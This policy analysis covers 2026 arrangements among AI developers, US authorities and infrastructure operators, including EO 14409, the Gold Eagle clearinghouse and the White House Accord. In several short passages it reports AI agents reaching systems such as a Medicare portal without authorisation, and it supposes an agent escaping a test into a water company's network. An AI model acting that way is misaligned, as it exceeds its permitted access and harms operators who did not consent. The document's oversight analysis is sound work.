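# Assurance compacts between frontier AI developers, government and critical infrastructure operators: design options and precedents

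## The three parties and what each needs from the others

An assurance compact is a voluntary or semi-formal agreement in which the companies that build the most capable AI models, public authorities, and the owners of power grids, banks, hospitals and similar systems promise each other specific conduct, information and checks. These agreements became a practical matter in 2026, when AI models began to find thousands of flaws in software that infrastructure depends on. As of early December 2026, no single agreement fully covers all three parties, though several partly do.

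### Terms and legal forms

A *compact* is a voluntary agreement among these parties. *Assurance* is evidence that a system or organisation is as safe or secure as claimed, checked by someone other than the party making the claim. A company's announcement that its model cannot help an intruder break into a bank is only a claim. It starts to become assurance when, for example, a government laboratory tries to make the model help with a break-in and reports what happened.

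A *developer* is a company that trains frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. An *operator* owns or runs critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water, banking, health care or telecommunications. An *authority* is a government body that takes part in a compact by receiving information, testing, coordinating or regulating. A compact can include several authorities from one country, each with a different job.

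*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a guide that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies, always uses "safety" on its own to mean physical safety, such as protecting people from drowning, burns or inhaling chlorine. AI developers use the word much more broadly, for example to cover which tasks a model will help with. A developer and a water company could therefore sign a promise of "safety" and each understand it differently.

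Compacts vary in legal weight. The lightest form is a public pledge, in which a company announces what it will do and risks mostly its reputation if it does not. A memorandum or testing agreement goes further and names what each side must provide. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models, works under agreements of this kind. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give CAISI access to unreleased models, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, and developers sometimes reduced a model's safeguards so that CAISI's testers could probe further. CAISI has no permanent legal standing.

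A membership contract binds a firm to the rules of a body it joins. Information-sharing centres (ISACs), where firms in one sector warn each other about threats and flaws, are bodies of this kind.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which lawyers cite as Executive Order 14409. He told federal agencies to form a clearinghouse that receives reports of software flaws, confirms and ranks them, and coordinates repair. It opened in July as Gold Eagle. He also told agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get them. A trusted partner is an organisation that receives early access, meaning it can use a model, or learn what the model has found, before public release. The agencies must follow these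 instructions, but developers can decline to take part, since the order disclaims any power to require licences or clearance before release. The order also gives no one a right to enforce it in court against the government, so a rural hospital that hoped for help under the order and got none would have no claim under it.

Statute can also support a voluntary scheme by changing the legal position of those who take part. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, for example, has given legal protections to American firms that share information about cyber threats. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* pointed out in July 2026, however, that Congress had authorised the core protections only until 30 September.

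### Operational technology, and why it is slow to update

Much of an operator's computing is the same as any office's, but operators also run operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment. Engineers commonly describe OT in layers. The lowest layer is the sensors and actuators that touch the physical process. The next is programmable logic controllers. Help Net Security's *US agencies warn of AI-powered attacks on Siemens industrial controllers* (2026) describes these as small industrial computers that open valves, run pumps and control machinery. The higher layers are the screens staff use to supervise a process, then the systems that keep records for a whole site, and finally the ordinary business network.

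Unlike an office laptop, a controller that keeps a plant running often cannot be updated until a planned shutdown, and the update may not exist yet. ilSoftware.it's *Hai aggiornato PHP?*, an Italian account of one flaw's aftermath, explains that the faulty component often sits inside a device's firmware, its built-in software, which the owner cannot change. The manufacturer has to adapt the repair, check that the rest of the firmware still works with it, and issue a new version before the operator can schedule the update.

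Operators have also had good reason to be cautious about patching. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator who now heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told AFP that most businesses had tolerated essentially no risk of breaking a working system, so they tested every patch at length before installing it (Khaleej Times, *'Tech debt coming due'*, 2026). He thinks they no longer have time for this. Where managers will not approve any downtime, operators fall back on workarounds. In SC Media's *Critical bugs in Siemens, Schneider Electric gear top CISA advisory*, a security specialist advised owners of one vulnerable Siemens server to filter out hostile traffic before it reaches the server. Some equipment will not get a patch at all because its manufacturer no longer exists.

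### How the parties depend on each other

Developers' models can find flaws in software that operators run, even when the operators have never bought an AI product. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (2026) describes a test by the security company Forescout, which built a search tool around Anthropic's generally available Claude models. The researchers used it to examine ten versions of networking software of the kind used in industrial and medical equipment. They confirmed 99 flaws, 66 of them previously unknown, for between $1,200 and $2,300 in model costs. Siemens has since identified affected controllers in three of its building automation lines.

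The search took about 10 hours of automated analysis and 80 hours of human validation, compared with roughly nine months of manual code analysis in an earlier project. This comparison somewhat overstates the tool's advantage, because it excludes the work of building the tool and because seven of the ten targets had been studied before. Still, an attacker could run the same search with the same models.

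The researchers could confirm fewer than a third of the 312 distinct candidate flaws from the test, so a raw list of AI findings overstates the problem. The tool also rediscovered only 33 of the 82 flaws already on record, so an AI scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that a device is sound.

Operators also install AI in their own systems. According to the agencies' guide, predictive models typically work in the layers near the equipment, while large language models typically stay on the business network, sometimes working on data exported from the plant. Operators commonly use models for maintenance, forecasting from a site's operating records which machines will need repair. If the site then changes its production process, the new data no longer resemble the training data, and the forecasts can get worse without anyone noticing. The agencies also warn of false alarms that distract staff,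 and of staff losing the skill to run equipment by hand. The operator bears the physical consequences of these problems, but whoever built or supplied the model has much of the information needed to anticipate them (what data the model was trained on, where it fails and when it changes).

The last form of dependence can arise without any purchase or flaw report. Developers' agents, AI systems that take actions on their own, can reach an operator's systems without permission, as in the incident involving a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. The operator may have no contract with the developer and not know whom to call. Existing law fits such cases poorly. Trump's June order directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into a computer illegally, which suits deliberate crime better than it suits a company whose agent strayed while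 doing something else. A compact could settle in advance who has to notify whom, and how fast.

### Who knows what

The developer is the first to learn what a model can do. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding software flaws, on 7 April 2026. WaterISAC's bulletin to the water sector, *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), came out nine days later. By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical. According to the same update, the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. The developer cannot tell on its own which of those flaws are in a pumping station, or what would happen if the pumps stopped.

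Operators hold the knowledge of what would fail, what could run by hand in the meantime, and how soon a repair could be made, but that knowledge is often incomplete. When five US agencies warned in August 2026 about attacks on Siemens controllers, they urged organisations to list every such device on their networks and to pass the warning to their contractors, since an owner may not know that its controllers are reachable from the internet. Small operators have the least capacity to find out. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, John Watters of the security firm iCounter described a water utility with one IT person who looks after everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers. Watters sells security, but his point does not depend on his products.

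Authorities know the threats. In their August warning, the National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency reported that attackers were using AI to write scripts that read and alter the controllers' memory. The agencies judged that the attackers were mostly studying their targets so they could cause disruption later. A single utility that noticed odd traffic could hardly have worked that out. Authorities also hold legal powers that the other two parties lack, such as the power to prosecute, though the June order gives them no new power to make a private operator patch its systems.

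Authorities lack the detail they need to tell which warnings matter. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* reported in October on comments by Jay Gazlay, CISA's acting head of vulnerability management. "Most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored," he said, and he needs proof of what a flaw can do before he tells anybody to act. He wants defenders to prioritise flaws in internet-facing systems and flaws that attackers are already using. But an organisation can only do this if it knows what technology it runs and where it is exposed.

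Daniel estimates that attackers have historically exploited five or six percent of flaws. If that rate applied to the ten thousand from Anthropic and its partners, attackers would exploit about five or six hundred of them, though the rate may well not apply because those flaws were all serious. Identifying the ones attackers would exploit would require knowing how easily a model can exploit each flaw, what attackers are trying, and where the software is running. No two of the parties have all of that knowledge between them.

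### One flaw from discovery to repair

The wolfSSL case shows the limits of a two-party arrangement. wolfSSL is an encryption library used by about five billion devices and apps, including routers and industrial tools, according to Hackread's *wolfSSL Vulnerability Hits IoT, Routers and Military Systems, Update to 5.9.1 Now*. Claude found a flaw in it that would let an attacker forge the digital certificates used to verify whether a connection can be trusted.

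Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* gives the dates. Anthropic logged the flaw on 26 March 2026 and reported it to the library's maintainers, who acknowledged it the same day. It also published a cryptographic fingerprint of its report so that outsiders could later confirm that the text had not changed, but they cannot do so yet because the full text behind the fingerprint mentions other flaws that remain secret. The maintainers released a patch on 8 April, 13 days after the report, and published their own advisory the next day. On 13 April, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *wolfSSL security advisory (AV26-344)* (2026) encouraged users to update. Anthropic made its report public on 2 June.

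This went about as well as one could ask between the developer and the maintainers. But none of those dates is when a router or an industrial controller received the new version. An operator would have to know that a device it had bought contained wolfSSL before it could act on the Canadian notice. Gazlay therefore urges buyers to demand a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product.

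Two flaws in the programming language PHP, which came to light through an OpenAI model, show the period after a patch more clearly. The PHP project released its fix on 21 October 2026. Help Net Security's *What the PHP2Shell vulnerability means for Fortinet, Cisco and Palo Alto customers* (2026) reported a day later that Palo Alto Networks had confirmed the flaws in every version of its firewall software and had no fixed release, while Cisco was still checking 31 products and services. SecurityWeek named Siemens, Schneider Electric and ABB, which all make industrial control equipment, among the companies with affected products. By 4 November the Dutch cyber security authority had counted 948 potentially affected products, 215 of them vulnerable and 185 already fixed, according to ilSoftware.it. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* relayed a security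 firm's finding that a campaign of break-ins began on 23 October, two days after PHP's fix.

In both cases, the people who had to write the fix were software library maintainers, volunteers and equipment makers, who belonged to none of the three parties. If a compact leaves them out, its signatories will promise operators fixes that the signatories cannot make themselves.

No two of the three parties could have closed the gap by themselves either. Under an agreement between developer and authority, like CAISI's, the authority can learn early that a model can find such flaws, but it would still have to guess which plants use the library. SecureWorld also notes that CAISI's testing mostly concerns ordinary information systems and misses much of what could go wrong in operational technology. An agreement between developer and operators protects only the operators that sign it. POWER magazine's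 *Project Glasswing* described Anthropic's programme at its launch as a coalition of 12 major technology companies, and advised grid operators, whose control systems are decades old, on how to prepare from outside it. Authorities and operators that deal only with each other can exchange warnings about attacks under way, as they did in August, but they won't know what the next model will be able to do.

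There are three main views of how to bring the parties into one arrangement. The first is that government should lead voluntary coordination, the second is that industry should regulate itself under public supervision, and the third is that agreement works only on top of binding duties. They differ on six questions: who should be responsible for what, whether firms will share the information that matters and under what legal protection, who gets early access and whether there is time to use it, whether competitors can inspect each other, whether outsiders can check developers and operators, and what makes the parties keep voluntary promises.

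## The first view: voluntary coordination led by government

The officials who built the American arrangements of 2026 think government should bring developers and operators together, share what it knows about threats, and leave every company free to decline. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, who was National Cyber Director until November, were among those who led the work.

Supporters of voluntary coordination argue first that it is faster than legislation. The White House announced a working clearinghouse six weeks after President Trump signed the order that called for it, and a law would almost certainly have taken longer. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that Cairncross promised "vulnerability and patching coordination at a speed and scale never seen before" at the launch.

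They also count on willing cooperation. In the White House (2026) launch announcement, Bessent described the Treasury as "working hand in hand with the private sector". Companies own the models and employ many of the people who can fix the software, so the government needs their help whatever the law requires. A company that fears a penalty also has a reason to disclose as little as it can. Tyler Fordham of the security company Dark Wolf raised a similar worry in TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*, arguing that the clearinghouse should support and fund defenders and should not become "just another federal compliance initiative".

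Finally, they oppose licensing that would delay releases. Trump called off the signing of an earlier version of the order on 21 May, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to binarybreakaway's blog post *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* likewise attributes the withdrawal to concerns about American competitiveness. There is also a security argument against delay. A model that can find flaws for an attacker can also find them for a defender, so holding it back delays some repairs. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the order directs officials to use their early access to look for ways of making infrastructure more secure.

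### What Executive Order 14409 instructs

The order gives compulsory instructions only to the government. Section 2 directs CISA to speed up the defence of civilian federal agencies' systems by issuing Binding Operational Directives, which those agencies must obey. The order offers private operators help. CISA is to make security tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate", easier to obtain for bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The order provides no new money for this, but it asks the budget office to check whether existing grant programmes have funds available for AI tools that detect flaws.

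Section 2(d) gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form the clearinghouse, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. The clearinghouse is to confirm and rank flaws, coordinate their repair and look for flaws itself. It is also to "deconflict" searches, so that two teams do not search the same program.

Section 3(a) requires agencies to build a classified test of a model's skill at cyber operations and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models reach that level, after consulting CISA's director and others. The test covers only cyber skill, so it would miss a model that was poor at hacking but gave a plant's engineers dangerously bad advice. A developer that does not know the threshold cannot tell whether its model is covered, so section 3(b) lets developers ask the government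 while a model is still in development.

Section 3(b) also allows a developer to give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Some press accounts, including SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026), describe this as 30 days before public release, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* follows the text of the order. As written, the government gets the model first, then the trusted partners, then everyone else. This sequence matters to operators because a utility or bank among the partners could use the model on its own systems before attackers had it, but the order sets no minimum time between the partners' access and public release. Developers and the government choose the partners together, and the order gives no criteria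 beyond promoting "secure innovation" and strengthening the security of infrastructure.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. It does not stop an agency from restricting a model under another law, and one agency had done so before the end of June.

### How Gold Eagle works

The White House announced the Gold Eagle clearinghouse on 14 July 2026, 12 days after the order's deadline. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The launch announcement refers to open-source software partners and critical infrastructure companies but does not name any. The administration had also not identified the contributing AI companies at launch,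 though Anthropic has said it would take part.

Reports of flaws come in through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a web platform that the government runs with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Anyone can file a report. According to Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, a briefing for company lawyers, people can report anonymously or leave contact details if they want to join the discussions with the software's maker.

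The next step is to check the reports and remove duplicates. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, which summarised CISA's description from August, Gold Eagle does this in bulk for reports produced with AI. Reports that meet the standards for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder and the software's maker keep a flaw private until there is a fix. The lawyers' briefing gives the opposite order, with VINCE receiving the reports and passing them to Gold Eagle. The two accounts may describe different parts of one connected system, but together they leave unclear where a researcher should report an urgent flaw.

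Staff then have to decide which confirmed flaws need attention first. At the Black Hat security conference in August, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization", according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley. Government has an advantage in setting these priorities because it knows more than most companies about which industries foreign intelligence services and criminal gangs are trying to break into.

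The last step is repair, which Gold Eagle can coordinate but cannot order. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at the Software Engineering Institute, handles disclosure to the companies or volunteers who maintain the software. Those maintainers write the patch, and Gold Eagle is to pass ranked warnings and advice to agencies and operators. If a patch is impossible, as it often is for custom industrial equipment, the clearinghouse could help most by advising on other ways to reduce the risk.

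When Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not specified which agency would run daily operations, how it would protect sensitive data, or how the initiative would fit with CISA's existing programmes, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). CISA partly addressed the last point in August, saying that Gold Eagle is an additional channel for reports, that VINCE remains the main tool for disclosure, and that neither replaces the work private companies already do.

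### Security experts' doubts, and the results so far

A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) gathered objections from people with years of experience handling software flaws. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of Corridor, a company that secures AI-written code, saw no need for the government to intervene. He pointed out that Congress had already assigned CISA to raise awareness of flaws, and that the administration had since cut the agency's staff and frozen many of its partnerships with operators. He would rebuild CISA and leave the rest to the private sector.

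The Linux Foundation had set up a coordination scheme called Akrites with support from Anthropic and Microsoft. The software security company Chainguard had launched Athena with Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase. IBM and Red Hat had launched Lightwell. These private schemes support the officials' claim that companies will cooperate without being forced to, but they also make it less obvious why that cooperation has to go through the federal government. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, said the need for a separate clearinghouse was unclear when the government could give existing structures more resources.

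Katie Moussouris, who heads the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, said that a clearinghouse that confirmed findings, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected would bring "real value if it is executed well". But she doubted that it could coordinate searches for flaws worldwide, because researchers who had not joined would keep scanning whatever they liked. She thought it could more realistically aim to stop federal agencies from duplicating one another's searches.

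Moussouris's objection about staffing seems to me the most serious. She said that CERT/CC lacked the funding for enough analysts to run a programme of this size, and that without more money reports could wait for weeks or months. The Software Engineering Institute's answer, according to its spokesman Paul Ruggiero, is that VINCE would use AI to analyse and rank reports before they reached CERT/CC. That would help with sorting, but people would still have to contact the maintainers and agree on a fix, and the maintainers would still have to write it. Participants at a forum held on 30 July by the CVE Program, which assigns identifying numbers to publicly known flaws, described AI as adding work at every stage from sorting to repair (CVE Program, 2026).

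Experts disagreed about how much a central body needs to check the reports. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, called the worry about validation "probably a bit outdated" because organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. Joshua Copeland, cybersecurity director at the software company Crescendo, told TechTarget that Gold Eagle would need minimum standards of evidence and independent technical checks. Lorenc may well be right about skilled teams using the best models, but Copeland's checks still seem worth having because Gold Eagle accepts reports from anyone, and Forescout's researchers could not confirm most of their tool's candidate flaws.

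The experts Cybersecurity Dive interviewed gave the most support to the clearinghouse's possible role in publicising new patches. Lorenc said that telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it was "a really important role for the government". He did not expect researchers to report to Gold Eagle first, though he thought they might turn to it when a flaw needed national coordination. His company runs one of the industry schemes, so he has an interest in where reports go, but Moussouris made much the same point about researchers outside the programme.

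The choice of the Treasury to lead also drew criticism. Large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos model, which helps explain the choice, and National Law Review inferred from the Treasury's statements that financial institutions would come first. Moussouris argued that disclosure depends on trust, and that researchers and software makers had built decades of trust with CERT/CC and had working relationships with CISA, but had no such relationships with the Treasury. The arrangement is also an odd fit for water plant owners, whose equipment and regulators have little to do with finance.

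It is also uncertain whether enough companies will contribute. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, said participation could be one of the biggest obstacles. A lawyer quoted in Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026) warned that a bank's reports could expose it to regulators or lawsuits, and the law that protects such sharing was due to expire at the end of September.

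Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* made the broader complaint that the US government and most private organisations still lacked basic processes for handling flaws. The day after the clearinghouse's launch, CISA and the NSA published guidance on disclosure with counterparts in Britain, the Netherlands and Japan, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. Guidance can improve how an organisation handles reports, but it does not supply the analysts Moussouris said were missing.

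Gold Eagle's achievements are hard to judge. The White House said on launch day that it had already begun to receive and rank flaws from across industries. In August, Moussouris urged officials to record a baseline, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published count of the flaws that Gold Eagle has confirmed or helped to repair.

It is also unclear whether Gold Eagle played any part in handling the PHP flaws of October. It was built for flaws like these, which sat in open-source code that many manufacturers had put into their own products. If anyone was coordinating the repairs, the work did not reach every important manufacturer in time, since Palo Alto Networks still had no fixed release a day before the break-ins began. A voluntary clearinghouse might have done no better even with ample staff, because it cannot force a company to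 patch faster or to tell others about a flaw early. The officials' main argument is speed, but without published results outsiders cannot tell whether Gold Eagle has made repairs any faster.

### The August framework

The order's other main product was the framework for early access to models, due on 1 August. On 3 August an official confirmed, without giving details, that the administration had finalised it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. SiliconANGLE, citing The Information, reported the same day that companies would review a draft.

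More than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, attended the meeting on 4 August at the Office of the National Cyber Director. The fullest account is *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Participation was voluntary, and the White House would disclose the details only to the companies that attended. The framework covered closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, but for the time being left out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Those present were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, and it was unclear whether the text was final.

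The administration said it had a framework, but it was uncertain whether the companies had agreed to it. As of early December, there appears to be no public text showing what they accepted. The White House had also not put any one department in charge. Cairncross, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were leading the work together.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a developer that knew them could train a model to look weaker than it is. That reason does not apply to the terms of participation. Telling a hospital how long the government keeps a model, or when trusted partners receive it, would not help an attacker or a developer trying to game the test.

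The gap for open-weight models also matters because a developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, whereas it can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards after release. An open-weight model that became good enough at finding flaws would reach operators and attackers on the same day, with no early access for the government or its partners. Operators would have no time to prepare, although defenders can also use open models, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that these models strengthen security.

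### How the government handled releases meanwhile

The government was already restricting models while agencies were designing the voluntary framework. In mid-June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued an export-control directive that led Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. SiliconANGLE described Fable as the public version of Mythos, and reported that officials feared foreign adversaries would use it against American companies and infrastructure. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the end of June to a small group of trusted partners. According to 高, officials had to approve access case by case.

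Both episodes resemble what the order says it does not authorise. A company that cannot offer a model to a customer until an official approves that customer is working under something close to a permit, even if the law does not call it one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the result a system of "soft compliance". In her view, a developer cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

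Defenders of the first view could plausibly reply that these restrictions were stopgaps, and that an agreed framework would make such interventions rarer. The restrictions also showed that the government could act quickly. But they weaken the claim that companies cooperated willingly. If a company submits its model because it would otherwise probably face an export ban, its consent is little evidence of how a purely voluntary scheme would work.

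Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what criteria officials used to evaluate models and to question the basis for the restrictions on Anthropic. They wanted clear, public rules instead of shifting instructions from the White House, and they asked the administration to work with Congress on a federal law. The officials' reply that companies take part voluntarily does not address the senators' objection, which concerned measures that were compulsory or nearly so. The White House shared the framework's details only with the companies at the meeting, so the request for public rules was not met.

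### The November outages and the change of leadership

In November a series of outages hit banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies. *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) listed a nationwide halt to flights, a worldwide failure of Microsoft's Outlook email service and disruption to the NSA's classified network. A Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times carried as *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, attributed the outages to patches for flaws that AI had found.

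Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told lawmakers that investigators had seen nothing to indicate the outages were related. CBS News' *White House national cyber director leaving his post, official says* reports that he was "98% confident" that malicious foreign activity was not the cause, though he admitted he had never seen so many outages in so short a time. His answer does not rule out the Journal's explanation, because several organisations could each have broken their own systems by patching in a hurry, with no attacker and no direct link between the failures.

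If the Journal is right, faster patching has a serious drawback, and operators' old habit of testing every patch at length looks more reasonable. A clearinghouse could reduce the problem by telling operators which patches can wait. Mandiant, a security company, had reported in March that patches arrived an average of seven days after attackers could exploit a flaw. Officials therefore have good reason to press for faster patching, but only of flaws that attackers are likely to use.

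An arrangement without a statute or a designated department depends heavily on particular officials, so a change of personnel could interrupt it even if the companies remained willing. Cairncross, who had implemented the June order and was one of the three officials leading the framework, lost his post on 19 November. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, took over as acting director. A week later the White House said it was reorganising how it handles cyber policy and operations, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026). CISA still had no confirmed director, and senators had questioned the nominee, Michael LoSapio, about proposed cuts to the agency's budget and staff.

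That month, an unauthorised user gained access to some systems at the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, and the bureau took some of them offline. Moussouris had warned in August that gathering unpatched flaws in one place would create "a juicy target for adversaries". The breach is weak evidence about the security of VINCE, which the government runs with Carnegie Mellon, but it makes it harder for the Treasury to ask companies to trust it with their secrets.

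Financial regulators defended their record at a House hearing in early December. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the Fed worked "very closely" with the financial sector on how it uses AI to find and patch flaws. Representative Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, was not persuaded that the regulators took the threat seriously enough, and said "things will change here" in January, when Democrats would take control of Congress.

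## The second view: industry regulates itself under public supervision

The second view is that companies that build frontier models should write the safety rules and pay for the checks, while public officials supervise them and step in when they fail. Bessent, who helped set up Gold Eagle, has also argued for this. "It is the people at the labs who have to accept responsibility," he said in October, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*.

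The best argument for self-regulation is that developers have the expertise. Testing a frontier model takes a lot of computing time and people skilled enough that developers would want to hire them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, therefore wants industry to pay most of the cost of a new standards body, as he proposes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He has an interest in the outcome, but critics of industry funding agree with him that developers have the skilled people.

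A second argument is that an accident at one developer harms all of them. By September 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Voters and politicians are unlikely to distinguish carefully between developers, so each developer has a reason to want its rivals to avoid accidents. American nuclear operators reasoned the same way when they founded their own inspection body, INPO, in 1979. The argument is weaker when a rival's accident mostly sends customers to its competitors.

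Supporters also point out that an industry body can change its rules faster than a legislature such as Congress can amend a statute. Hassabis would have his proposed standards body update its tests about every three months at first and drop any that had become outdated as models improved.

Private standards can become almost compulsory even without a new regulator. Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation founded in the 1890s, gained much of its influence because building codes, insurers and retailers required its certificates. Banks and hospitals could refuse to buy from a developer that had not passed an agreed test, though this would not address models that reach their systems without their approval.

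### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The main product of this approach so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and that same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it.

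The commitments fit on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which sets out four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the company must also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
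2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The promise about hacking matters most to operators. Suppose a developer's agent escaped from a test and got into a water company's network. The developer's monitoring should catch it. If the monitoring failed, the internal team or the auditor should find out why, and the board committee should make sure the developer fixed the problem. But none of the four layers requires the developer to tell the water company or the government, or to publish the auditor's findings.

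The accord also leaves a lot to each company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a single method of testing. Two developers could both truthfully say that an outsider had audited them, even if one audit had been far more thorough. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could reduce the differences over time.

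The accord is not legally enforceable and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Its text says that the steps may eventually make sense as laws or regulations, and that the companies are committed to them whether or not the law requires them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by lawyers at Crowell & Moring, describes an apparent change of direction since June, when the White House set out to examine models itself before release.

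Zuckerberg defended the accord as "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence that each laboratory's technology will work as intended. But Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Alex Karp of Palantir attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon matter here because many operators run their business systems on the two companies' cloud services.

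### The deadlines announced in December

The accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when officials met the six signatories again. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports what the White House said they had agreed:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
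| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the order of the steps is awkward, because the companies are to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards for the controls those auditors will examine. A board committee that met in early January might be reviewing compliance before its company had any such standards. The wording on the committees is also weaker than the rest, because a company that aimed to hold a meeting and failed would arguably have kept its promise.

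None of these dates had arrived by early December, so it is too soon to say whether the companies will meet them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Public supervision of the accord falls mainly to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises the best-known American example of industry self-regulation. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, director of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

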